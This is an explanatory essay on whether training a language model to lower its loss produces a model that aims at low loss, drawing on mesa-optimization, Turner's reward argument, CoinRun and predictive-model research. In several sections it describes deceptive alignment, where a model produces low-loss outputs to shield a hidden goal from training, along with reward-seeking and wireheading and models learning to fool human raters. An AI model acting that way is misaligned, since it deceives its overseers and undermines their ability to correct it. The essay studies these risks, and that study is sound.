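# Training loss as a selection pressure and as a predictor's goal

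## What is the difference between being trained to lower a loss and wanting low loss?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, rather than writing the program's rules themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's predictions are.

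AI safety researchers disagree about what training a network to lower its loss produces. On one view, the network learns grammar, facts and the habits of writers, and low loss is simply a result of that knowledge. On another view, a capable enough network could come to treat low loss as a goal, much as some students work for the grade and would drop the subject if they could get the grade without it. The two kinds of network could make identical predictions on ordinary text, but they might act very differently where good scores and good predictions no longer go together, which is why the question matters for safety.

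### How training works

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. At each position in a document the network produces its probabilities, and the training program then looks up the token that actually follows and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss, or training loss:

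$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x_t for the token at position t, and N for the number of tokens. If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is −ln 0.25 = 1.386 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The loss would be 0.105 nats at a probability of 0.9 and 4.605 nats at 0.01, and it is zero only at a probability of 1.

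Under this formula, accurate probabilities give a lower average loss than overconfident ones. Suppose a phrase continues with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" the other 30%. A network that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.611 nats on the phrase. A network that puts 0.99 on "tea" and 0.01 on "coffee" is usually right, but its loss is so high when "coffee" appears that its average is 1.389 nats. No predictor that sees only the text so far can average below 0.611 here. The lowest achievable loss on real text is therefore above zero, and a predictor reaches it by matching the true frequencies.

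Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For every weight, the training program works out how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This step is credit assignment. The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where η is a small step size. In the example with a probability of 0.25, the update pushes up the raw score that the network gave to the right token, with a force proportional to the missing 0.75, and pushes down the score of each rival token in proportion to the probability that the network had wasted on it. The program repeats this on batch after batch of text.

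The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Slides from RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* give an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a document listing office-holders might.

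Developers then train the base model further to turn it into an assistant, and much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes an output, and a reward, which may come from human ratings or an automatic check, scores it. In the simplest version, the update for an output τ with reward R(τ) follows R(τ) ∇ ln π_θ(τ), where π_θ(τ) is the probability that the model gave to that output. In pretraining, the update follows ∇ ln p_θ(x), where x is text from the corpus. Both updates raise the probability of a sequence. In pretraining, every sequence has the same weight, and the model's outputs don't affect what text it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the model's own choices determine which outputs are rewarded, and the size of the reward scales the update.

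### Scoring well, scoring best and aiming at the score

People who say that a language model "minimizes its loss" may mean any of three things. The first is that the model gets a low loss, which anyone can check by running it on text it has not seen. The second is that no other predictor would get a lower loss. The third is that the model aims for a low loss, which is a claim about why it produces the outputs it does.

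Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, examine the claim of best possible performance. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize it hard.) They give the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption to the common belief that training yields a model which satisfies its training objective. Formally, the assumption holds if the trained model $f_{\hat\theta}$ is among the functions with the lowest loss of all:

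$$f_{\hat\theta} \in \arg\min_{f} \mathcal{L}(f)$$

The minimum here runs over every possible function, including those that no network could represent, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the loss on the whole range of cases that the model will meet in the world, of which the training data are only a sample. Maier and colleagues then split the distance between the trained model and the ideal predictor $f^*$ into three parts:

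$$\mathcal{L}(f_{\hat\theta}) - \mathcal{L}(f^*) = \text{optimization error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}$$

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent the ideal predictor. For example, some web pages print the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. To put nearly all its probability on the right digits, as the ideal predictor would, a network would have to factor the product, which no network of practical size can do. Estimation error arises because the training data are finite and uneven, so a network can learn a pattern that holds only in the sample. An image classifier, for instance, can learn to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them and then fail on insects against other backgrounds. Optimization error arises because developers have limited computing power and stop training before gradient descent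 reaches the minimum, often on purpose.

Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as zero or greater, but the optimization error can be negative, since a network that stops training early sometimes does better on new data than the network that best fits the training sample. Their conclusion still holds because every network of a given design falls short of the ideal predictor by at least the approximation error. The assumption is therefore false wherever that error is above zero, as it surely is for real networks on real text. The argument doesn't establish how far short a model falls, and a model could strictly fail the assumption and still be an excellent predictor.

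Even if the assumption were true and a model had the lowest possible loss, we could not infer its aims from that. The condition above concerns a function from texts to probabilities, and many different computations can produce the same function. Two calculators can return the same answer to every sum even if one looks the answers up in a table and the other adds digit by digit. Similarly, two predictors could both have the lowest possible loss, though one works out what the writer is likely to say next and the other works out which output will get the lowest loss and gives that.

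Poor prediction also doesn't show that a model lacks a desire for low loss. A chess player can badly want to win and still lose every game, and a model could aim at low loss and predict poorly. Maier and colleagues' evidence against the Objective Satisfaction Assumption shows that training is imperfect. It is not evidence against a desire for low loss, because an imperfect training process could still produce a model with that desire.

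### "Optimized for" and "optimizing"

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave this distinction much of its vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call what a system is optimized to do its purpose, and what the system itself optimizes for, if anything, its goal. For example, a bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, because a human designer searched through possible designs for one that would. The cap has no goal, because it doesn't search for anything itself.

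Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. The network it trains may or may not be one. An ordinary image classifier, for example, is optimized for low error but generally runs no such search. If a network does run one, they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its objective a mesa-objective. The objective used in training, such as cross-entropy loss, is the base objective.

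The base objective and the mesa-objective can differ without anyone noticing during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find its way through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red. An agent that aims at doors and an agent that aims at red things earn the same reward, so the reward gives gradient descent no basis for selecting one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent would head for a door and the second for a red object.

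The base objective need not persist inside the model after training, because the outputs then depend only on the weights and the input. The loss shaped the weights, but the program that computed it no longer runs. When a base model continues a user's sentence, there is usually no actual next token to compare with, and so no loss. Low loss can play a part in the model's behavior at that point only if the weights somehow represent it.

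Hubinger and colleagues also warn against inferring a system's goal from its behavior. Anyone can describe a system as if it were pursuing whatever its actions bring about, and they call the objective recovered this way the behavioral objective. Even a brick has one, which is to behave like that brick. Saying that a language model acts as if it were minimizing its loss describes its behavioral objective and leaves open what the model computes. Hubinger and colleagues offer no evidence that language models contain mesa-optimizers, and they say in a note that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. So it would be rash to make "wanting" depend on finding an explicit search inside the network.

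The phrase "inner misalignment" now covers two different gaps. Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" for the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective, which concerns aims. Maier and colleagues report that "inner misalignment" is also used for the gap between the trained model and the ideal predictor, which concerns performance. A network without any goals could be misaligned only in the second sense.

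The same confusion of performance with aims appears in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF* (Christiano, 2023), a post on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers as the reward. One reader claimed that nobody knows what an assistant model optimizes for, but that we know quite exactly that a base model optimized for next-token prediction. A reply pointed out that we know what both models were optimized *for*, which is log loss (another name for cross-entropy loss) for the base model and an estimate of reward for the assistant, but not what either is *optimizing*: "You don't know what either model is optimizing: how would you?" At most, one could guess that it resembles the training objective. The reader answered that base models train on vast amounts of text, so it is reasonable to think they are good at predicting it. That is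 a fair argument that base models score well, but the reply was about what they aim at.

### The two hypotheses

Several kinds of computation could produce a base model's skill. The model might be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a statistical model of which tokens follow which, or an imitator of the various people who write text. It might also be an agent that pursues some stand-in for good prediction, such as grammatical sentences, or an agent that tries to minimize its own loss. Most of the debate is about two broad hypotheses.

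A *data-modeling predictor* is a model that works out what text comes next without referring to its own loss anywhere in the computation. Given "The capital of France is", it draws on what it has learned about France and about how such sentences continue, and puts most of its probability on "Paris". The computation may be crude or extremely sophisticated, and it may include detailed models of the people who wrote the text.

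A *loss-seeking predictor* is a model that chooses its output because it expects that output to receive low loss. It too needs information about France, because it can't tell which output will score well without a good idea of what the text says. But it also represents the fact that something will score its output, works out which output would score best, and gives that one. On this sentence, the extra step doesn't change the output, which is still "Paris".

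Some cases fit neither hypothesis, such as the agent that pursues grammatical sentences. A real network could also be a mixture, modeling text in most contexts and reasoning about its score in a few.

"Wanting" here describes what governs the model's choices and implies nothing about feelings. A model wants low loss, in this sense, if it would choose low loss over accurate modeling of the text when it could not have both. Suppose a model has good evidence that a fault in the scoring program will cause the program to count "Lyon" as the right token in the sentence about France, although the document says "Paris". The data-modeling predictor still puts its probability on "Paris", while the loss-seeking predictor switches to "Lyon". The fault has to be in the scoring because, if someone had corrupted the document itself, "Lyon" would be the next token and a model that only predicts text would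 also have reason to expect it.

Even if the model switched to "Lyon", that would not show why it cares about its loss. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case they call deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other goal, understands the base objective, and pursues it during training only as a means to that other goal. Such a model might give low-loss outputs to keep gradient descent from changing its weights, and with them its real goal. It would count as loss-seeking for as long as this strategy served that goal. Low loss would be its *terminal goal*, something it wants for its own sake, only if it kept choosing low loss when doing so no longer served any other goal.

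## Can gradient descent instill a desire for low loss?

Gradient descent could lower a network's loss without making the network aim at low loss. The main argument for this is based on credit assignment. Gradient descent strengthens a computation when it improves the predictions, whatever the computation is about, so a network could keep improving without ever representing the loss.

### What changes a weight

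In each training step, the network first calculates its probabilities, which is called the forward pass, and the training program then computes the loss. The network therefore does the forward pass using only the text and its weights, without access to the loss or to any record of how it scored on earlier batches.

Vladimir Mikulik (2019), a coauthor of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, made the same point about reinforcement learning in *Utility ≠ Reward*. The reward plays no part in an agent's choice of action, because the training algorithm uses it only between actions, to adjust the policy (the function that picks the actions). Mikulik concluded that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, since "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to." That is too strong. People can work for their reputation after death, which they will never observe, because they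 have an idea of it. A network could also have an internal representation of its loss, and it already has much of what it would need to estimate that loss, since its probabilities for the next token imply an expected value. So knowing when the loss is calculated isn't enough. We also need to know whether training would build a representation of the loss and let it control the output.

The rule for updating a single weight *w* helps here. At one position in the text, the derivative of the loss is

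$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w}$$

where z_i is the raw score that the network gives to token i, p_i is the resulting probability, and y_i is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The term in brackets is the error in the probability of token i. The other term is the effect of the weight on that token's raw score. The program averages these derivatives over all the positions in a batch, and nothing else about the weight matters.

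The update does not depend on what a computation represents. Suppose part of a network starts to compute which token would score best. Gradient descent strengthens that part only if its result reaches the output and, on average, moves probability toward the tokens that come next. If the result never reaches the output, the derivative is zero. If the result makes the predictions worse, gradient descent weakens that part.

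### A worked example

Imagine a network whose output is a mixture of two computations. One is an ordinary predictor, which models the text. The other asks "what would score best?" and gives its answer as probabilities. If the ordinary predictor gives the true token a probability of *a*, the scoring computation gives it *b*, and the scoring computation has a share *w* of the output, then

$$p = (1-w)\,a + w\,b, \qquad L = -\ln p, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = -\frac{b-a}{p}$$

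Let *a* be 0.6 and let *w* start at 0.1, so the ordinary predictor starts with a share of 0.9. The table shows the results for three values of *b*.

| Probability the scoring computation gives the true token | Probability in the mixed output | Derivative of the loss with respect to *w* | Effect on *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.62 | −0.2/0.62 ≈ −0.32 | grows |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | no change |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | +0.1/0.59 ≈ +0.17 | shrinks |

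Gradient descent moves *w* against the derivative, so *w* grows when the derivative is negative. With a step size of 0.1, one update at *b* = 0.8 raises *w* from 0.1 to about 0.132 and lowers the loss on that token from 0.478 to 0.468 nats.

This calculation does not depend on the scoring computation being about the score. A grammar rule that gave the true token a probability of 0.8 would grow at the same rate, and so would a computation that aimed at the highest possible loss but mistakenly gave the true token 0.8.

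The middle row matters most for language models, because on ordinary text the output that scores best is also the best prediction of the text. Gradient descent therefore doesn't favor a scoring computation that only reproduces the ordinary prediction. Training may even weaken it, because it takes up capacity that the network could use to predict something else, and because developers often add a small penalty on large weights, which shrinks weights that don't help.

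On ordinary text, a computation that considers how its predictions will be scored has no advantage over an ordinary predictor with the same information. It could get a lower loss if it had a fact about France that the ordinary predictor lacked, but the improvement would come from that fact.

Gradient descent can bring in a computation that the network isn't yet using for its output, but only if that computation already scores tokens well. In the example, if *w* is 0 and *b* is 0.8, the derivative is −0.2/0.6, or about −0.33, so *w* starts to grow. A scoring computation made of random weights would give the true token a probability near zero. The derivative at *w* = 0 would then be about +1, which would keep the computation out of the output. The computation wouldn't improve either, because the derivatives for its internal weights are proportional to *w*, which is zero. A desire for low loss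 would therefore have to grow out of a computation that had developed for another purpose.

### Reward as an updater of cognition

Much of the later debate responds to an essay about reinforcement learning by Alex Turner (2022). *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that people misunderstand what reward does. A standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal," and many researchers took this to mean that a clever enough agent would try to maximize the signal. Turner, whose doctorate was in reinforcement learning theory, says he once believed this too.

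Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. The definition is about choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward. The same test applies to a loss-seeking predictor, with low loss in place of reward.

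Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. The person might have thought that it would be fun to see friends, that the pizza shop was nearby, and that a slice within reach was worth a bite. Most of these thoughts aren't about reward. A different person might go out thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be. Credit assignment would then strengthen that thought, and over time this person might come to act for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this can happen, but it happens most directly to someone whose thoughts about reward already guide their actions. Even then, some of the credit goes to other thoughts, such as where the shop is.

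Turner thinks the word "reward" is part of the problem because it suggests something pleasant that the agent receives, which makes seizing the source of reward sound tempting. Turner proposes "cognition-updater" instead. Suppose a human trains an AI to put away trash by pressing a button each time it succeeds, and the AI learns what the button does. On Turner's account, if the AI pressed the button itself, this would only make it press the button more in future. Training has strengthened the AI's thoughts about trash, and none of those gives it a reason to want that change. They may even give it a reason to avoid the button, since an AI that learned to care about the button would stop putting trash away. Turner thinks this is why most agents with goals of their own would avoid wireheading (triggering one's own reward directly), and why people usually do.

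One objection is that an agent could start out with thoughts like "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then grab the trash," which training would then strengthen. Turner replies that, by the same argument, training an agent in a room with blue walls could strengthen the thought "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then grab the trash." Both conditions are true whenever the agent succeeds. Nobody expects the agent to end up caring about blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to care about reward.

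Another objection is that training selects agents that get high reward. Turner agrees, but replies that it also selects for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, then selection for reward is equally strong selection for reaching the goal. As with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' maze, this selection doesn't favor an agent that aims at reward over one that aims at the goal. So "training selected this agent for X" doesn't imply "this agent optimizes X". Turner adds that evolution selected animals for spreading their genes but didn't produce animals that aim to do so.

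Turner argues that this is consistent with proofs that some reinforcement learning methods converge on a policy that gets the most reward possible, because those proofs assume an agent that tries everything. If the most rewarding thing in the world were a drug on the other side of the planet, such an agent would eventually travel there to take it. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so nobody trains agents that way, and the proofs don't apply to real agents.

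The essay's claims are more cautious than its title. Turner expects intelligent agents to place some weak, secondary value on reward, and grants that some people value it for its own sake. Turner also allows that some training algorithm might reliably produce reward optimizers. The essay leaves open what would happen if reinforcement learning started from a pretrained language model, and this gap later led to a revision of part of the argument.

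### From reward to loss

Turner's essay mentions loss only in passing, in a remark that loss signals, like rewards, provide updates that shape an agent's cognition. A few months later, Turner (2022) developed the idea in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, which uses "loss" and "reward" almost interchangeably. It compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A loss function can likewise shape a network without the network taking the loss as its goal.

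Researchers often say instead that training optimizes the network to get low loss. Turner reports that Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, likes to compare this description to Newtonian mechanics and the chisel picture to quantum mechanics. The first is convenient and usually works, while the second is closer to what happens but harder to reason with. People keep using the convenient description because it predicts scores very well, but it starts to mislead them when they use it to predict what a network is trying to do.

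The mechanism carries over completely to pretraining, because both kinds of training change weights according to their effect on outputs. The blue-wall question also carries over. When a network learns that "The capital of France is" leads to "Paris", predicting "Paris" lowers the loss, but "Paris" also has five letters and names a city. The network doesn't need to think about the loss at that moment any more than it needs to think about the number of letters.

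The point about equal selection may apply even better to loss than to reward. Human raters can approve of a wrong answer, so an agent that aims at approval can sometimes earn more reward than one that aims at being right. In pretraining, the program calculates the loss from the actual next token, so the predictor with the best probabilities for the text also has the lowest expected loss. Aiming at low loss therefore almost never produces a lower loss than aiming to model the text accurately, and gradient descent has almost no basis for favoring the aim of low loss.

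Other parts of Turner's argument depend on the agent making choices. The trash-collecting AI can stay away from the button, and the real agent never travels to find the drug. A model in pretraining doesn't choose its text, and it sees the right token whatever it predicted. It therefore can't avoid an experience that would change its values, or fail to learn something by never trying it. These parts of his argument against reward-seeking give no reason to doubt that pretraining could produce loss-seeking.

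There is also no exact equivalent of the convergence proofs. The closest case would be a predictor that reached the lowest possible loss on every input, including those where the scoring program had a fault. On those inputs, it would have to give the output that the faulty program scores best, so its choices would count as loss-seeking. But real networks don't reach the lowest possible loss even on ordinary text.

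Turner points out that "wanting low loss" can mean different things. A model might want the loss value stored in the computer to be low, or it might want its predictions to match the text as closely as possible, as measured by cross-entropy. Only the first desire would give the model a reason to overwrite the stored number. The credit-assignment argument applies to both, because neither desire changes the predictions on ordinary text.

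### Training a dog and breeding a dog

Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates part of Turner's argument in plainer terms. Ringer says that reward in ordinary reinforcement learning only determines how the weights change, and that the agent never gets anything like the biscuit a dog gets in training. Ringer therefore rejects the common comparison between reinforcement learning and dog training, in which the dog learns to sit in order to get biscuits.

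Ringer asks readers to imagine training from the model's side, supposing that the model is conscious. It wakes up in some situation with no memories, takes some actions, and falls unconscious. Then it wakes up again, slightly changed and again with no memories. It never sees the reward.

Ringer instead suggests comparing reinforcement learning to dog breeding. A breeder tells 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the ones that don't. After enough generations, the breeder has dogs that sit on command, although none was ever rewarded with a biscuit. Ringer concludes that we should think of reinforcement learning in terms of selection, not incentives.

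An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which Ringer describes, shows the difference. They trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and kept going right. The reward had strengthened whatever got the agent to the coin, and "always go right" did that as well as "go to the coin". This explains the behavior that Ringer at first found strange, having thought of the agent as wanting the coin during training and then wanting to go right during the test.

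The same change of view affects a common story about deception, in which people reward a model's answers, people can be fooled, and so the model learns to fool them to get more reward. Ringer separates two possibilities. Training may simply strengthen misleading answers that people approved of by mistake, without giving the model any goal. Or it may produce a model with a goal that closely tracks people's approval, and the model may then deceive people to achieve it. The first possibility has a clear equivalent in pretraining. A base model can learn to repeat a popular myth because web pages repeat it and predicting them lowers the loss, without having any desire for low loss.

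Ringer goes too far, however, in saying that because a model doesn't see the reward, any goal it learns will obviously be something other than getting reward. Mikulik makes the same mistake. Some of the dogs might sit because they want to please the breeder, and the breeder would keep them along with the rest.

Gradient descent can also improve a network much more directly than a breeder can improve dogs. A breeder has to wait for a dog that happens to be better, while gradient descent calculates a helpful change for every weight in a single network. But the calculation covers only small changes. If a desire for low loss helped only once it was fully formed, no small change toward it would lower the loss, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow toward it.

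*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026) gives another reason to compare training with breeding instead of natural selection: breeders choose their animals' environment much as developers choose the training text.

### Was the argument new?

In the comments on Turner's essay, Chris van Merwijk, another coauthor of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, wrote that the paper had already made the essay's basic point. The paper does distinguish what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes. Evan Hubinger, its lead author, added that the paper says explicitly that nobody knows how to get an agent that really optimizes a given reward function. He also wrote that most serious alignment researchers understood this by 2022.

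Turner replied that the essay also makes the point that a reward function is not a goal at all. In Turner's view, Hubinger and colleagues blur this by calling the reward or loss the "base objective", as if the model ought to adopt it. Van Merwijk considered this a difference in wording. The paper's account of deceptive alignment makes sense only if training strengthens computations that already exist in the model, so Hubinger and colleagues must have had this mechanism in mind.

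Turner had also seen researchers make the mistake after agreeing that the point was obvious. One senior researcher, asked privately what a certain training setup would produce, made the same mistake and acknowledged it. Van Merwijk thought this showed only that the idea is hard to communicate, for Turner as much as for the earlier authors. Turner later reread *Utility ≠ Reward*, was pleasantly surprised, and accepted that at least some people had understood the point before.

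Neither side in the dispute over credit defends the step from "training selected this model for low loss" to "this model wants low loss". To avoid this confusion, Richard Ngo, another researcher in the discussion, suggested distinguishing what the training algorithm optimizes from what the trained policy optimizes. For a base model, low loss is certainly the target of gradient descent, but the network's own target, if it has one, is a separate question. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) draws a similar line between the success metric that drives learning and the target state that an agent pursues. The two can differ most clearly after training stops, because the agent still acts but no longer learns from the metric.

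### What the argument leaves open

The argument shows that training on the loss doesn't necessarily produce a desire for low loss, but not that it can't. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a learning system, made this point about reward in the discussion of Turner's essay. He would have changed the claim that an agent won't try to maximize reward to say that it won't *necessarily* do so.

Byrnes's reason is that early training leaves several outcomes possible. Suppose that in an agent's first few examples, reward always comes with completing the task. The agent might come to want to complete the task, to get the reward, or both in some proportion, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. This conclusion is better than the one Turner's title suggests. The blue-wall question shows that reward is only one of many things an agent could come to want, but it doesn't rule reward out,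 so it is a reason against confidence in either direction.

An accurate idea of what the scoring program will accept could help a model decide what to output in any context, whereas the color of the blue wall doesn't help an agent decide what to do in a new room. Paul Christiano raised a similar objection, arguing that agents with a good understanding of the world would earn more reward by choosing whatever they expect to be rewarded.

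The argument also depends on which thoughts are available for training to strengthen. A new network has random weights and no concept of loss, so its early learning must be about text. But its training text includes papers, code and discussions about machine learning, and predicting those well requires some representation of what a loss is. Once the network had built that concept to predict text, gradient descent could connect it to predictions elsewhere if doing so helped. Turner's picture of an agent that has never thought about its reward doesn't fit such a network.

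Some readers of Turner's essay disagreed about what the gradient would then do. Wei Dai imagined a curious agent that receives its reward as an input, notices that the reward depends on its behavior, and asks itself whether to try to increase it. The agent might answer no, but a small change to its weights would make "yes" more likely and raise its expected reward, so training would push it that way. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had helped shape the essay, replied that there is no gradient toward an answer the agent never tries. Matthew Gray thought the mathematics clearly gives a gradient toward caring more about reward.

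The mixture example partly settles this for prediction loss. A gradient can exist even for a computation that has no share of the output, as Gray's side of the argument requires, and the model doesn't have to try anything first. But the gradient's direction depends on whether the computation would improve the predictions. If thinking about the loss leads to the same probabilities as thinking about the text, the gradient is zero, even though the model could care more about its loss.

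The type of algorithm matters too. The question post *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are programs that search through possible plans and pick the one with the highest predicted reward, since their developers have written the aim into the program. Turner added a note in 2023 that limits his essay to methods without this kind of planning. Pretraining resembles the methods his essay covers, because an ordinary base model produces its probabilities in one pass and nobody programs it to search for the output with the lowest loss. Any such search would have to arise from training.

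The argument is weakest in cases where predicting how the output will be scored would improve the score but predicting the text would not. Suppose a fault in the scoring program makes it count "Lyon" as the right answer on some training documents, and the scoring computation has somehow learned to predict this. The ordinary predictor gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.01, and the scoring computation gives it 0.9. If the ordinary predictor has a share of 0.9 and the scoring computation has a share of 0.1, the mixed output gives "Lyon" 0.099, and the derivative of the loss with respect to *w* is −0.89/0.099, or about −9. This is 28 times as large as the derivative when the scoring computation gave the true token 0.8.

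A few such cases could therefore outweigh many ordinary ones. But if some feature of the documents reveals the fault, gradient descent would reinforce a habit of answering "Lyon" whenever that feature appears as strongly as it would reinforce the scoring computation, and the habit would be much simpler to learn. Gradient descent would favor a desire for low loss only if the faults were too varied for separate habits to cover and the network could predict them from what it had learned about its own training.

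## Would a loss-seeking predictor behave differently from one that only models text?

During pretraining, a loss-seeking predictor and a data-modeling predictor with the same knowledge would give the same output on almost every document. This is because expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model outputs its actual probability estimates, and its predictions don't affect the text it has to predict. The two predictors could behave differently only where one of these conditions fails, or where the scoring program has a fault, as in the "Lyon" example.

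### Honest beliefs get the lowest loss

Suppose a loss-seeking predictor believes that the next word will be "tea" with probability 0.7 and "coffee" with probability 0.3. It can report any probability *r* for "tea", and its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = -0.7\ln r - 0.3\ln(1-r)$$

A predictor that believes the next word is "tea" with probability 0.7 and "coffee" with probability 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.611 nats if it reports those probabilities. If it reports 0.9 for "tea" instead, its loss falls from 0.357 to 0.105 when the word is "tea" but rises from 1.204 to 2.303 when the word is "coffee", and its expected loss rises to 0.765. The slope of the expected loss is −0.7/r + 0.3/(1−r), where r is the probability reported for "tea", and it is zero only at r = 0.7. The predictor therefore can't lower its expected loss by reporting anything other than its belief, however well it understands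 the scoring.

The same holds for any belief *q* over any number of tokens, because the expected loss of a report *r* splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = H(q) + D(q \,\|\, r)$$

The entropy H(q) measures how uncertain the belief is and doesn't depend on the report. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q‖r) measures how far the report is from the belief. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

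Some scoring rules aren't proper. Suppose developers scored each prediction by the probability it gave to the right word. Reporting an honest belief of 0.7 in "tea" would score 0.58 on average and reporting 1 would score 0.7, so a predictor seeking a high score would claim to be certain of "tea". Gradient descent would push a network toward the same false certainty. Unlike training on cross-entropy, training under that rule would distinguish a score-seeking predictor from an honest one.

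### Predictions that can't change the text

The calculation assumes that the report doesn't affect which word comes next, which holds in pretraining because the documents already exist.

Suppose a different program scored each prediction against the document as usual but then continued the text with a word drawn from the model's own probabilities. Suppose also that the text after "tea" is easier to predict than the text after "coffee", by one nat in total. Reporting 0.9 for "tea" instead of the predictor's actual estimate of 0.7 would add 0.154 nats of expected loss on the current word. But "tea" would appear 20 percentage points more often, which would reduce the expected later loss by 0.2 nats. A predictor trying to minimize its total loss would therefore exaggerate, and its best report would be about 0.84. In actual pretraining, exaggerating adds the 0.154 nats without reducing later loss.

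A comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), a post about how far ahead language models look, gives another example. A network has to predict two consecutive Fibonacci numbers (each is the sum of the two before it). One module predicts the tenth number, 55, and a second module, too small to compute Fibonacci numbers by itself, predicts the eleventh, 89. If the larger module wrote 55.0000000000034, the smaller module could read off the 34 and add it to 55. Training wouldn't produce this trick, because the smaller module receives the true 55 from the training data and never sees the larger module's output. The extra digits would also make the larger module's prediction worse.

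### What does the model take itself to be predicting?

Two models can make the same predictions on every training document and still have different prediction targets. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list nine structures that might explain a language model's skill. They set four aside because they want to know what a model would be like if it could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.

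Some researchers argue that a very capable predictor is unlikely to be a loose collection of rules of thumb, because predicting people should take some degree of optimization. They also reject a model of which tokens follow which and a simulator that picks from a stock of human characters, because what people write depends on their surroundings, and a good predictor has to model those as well as the writer. They argue that an agent pursuing a stand-in for prediction, such as grammatical sentences, would score worse than one pursuing prediction itself, and that further training should remove the difference. Any of the four could still describe part of a weaker model. The argument against rules of thumb is the least secure, since a large enough collection could include some that carry out optimization.

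Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues compare the remaining five by asking what "camera" each model tracks. The term comes from a thought experiment about a system that predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the correct prediction is an image of the diamond, so the system needs to model both the vault and the camera. A language model's camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training data, including what people write, which pages a program collects and how developers filter them.

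| Candidate | Its "camera" | How it chooses an output |
|---|---|---|
| Agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss | The contents of the training set, assuming that it is in training | Picks the output with the lowest expected loss |
| Agent maximizing long-run accuracy | Prompts over a long period, with their correct continuations | Picks a policy for the best overall accuracy, even if some predictions suffer |
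| Deceptive agent | Whatever its real goal concerns, such as the number of paperclips in the world | Picks the output that best serves that goal |
| General inductor | Every computable process that could have produced the data | Weights each process by the evidence for it and combines their predictions |
| Predictive model with a physical camera | A real process, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022" | Gives what that process is most likely to show next |

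The agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss is the loss-seeking predictor, and the agent maximizing long-run accuracy is similar but has a longer horizon. The general inductor and the predictive model with a physical camera are both data-modeling predictors, but they consider different explanations of the data. A general inductor gives some weight even to the possibility that someone is simulating the world it sees. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues worry that a future AI could exploit this by running many such simulations, so that the model predicted whatever the AI wanted. They want a model whose camera can only be physical, but they don't think theory can settle which kind training produces, so researchers would have to look inside the network.

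The deceptive agent is an example of deceptive alignment, described earlier. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think this is the main way an agent with a goal other than prediction could do well in pretraining, because an agent that pursued such a goal openly would predict less well.

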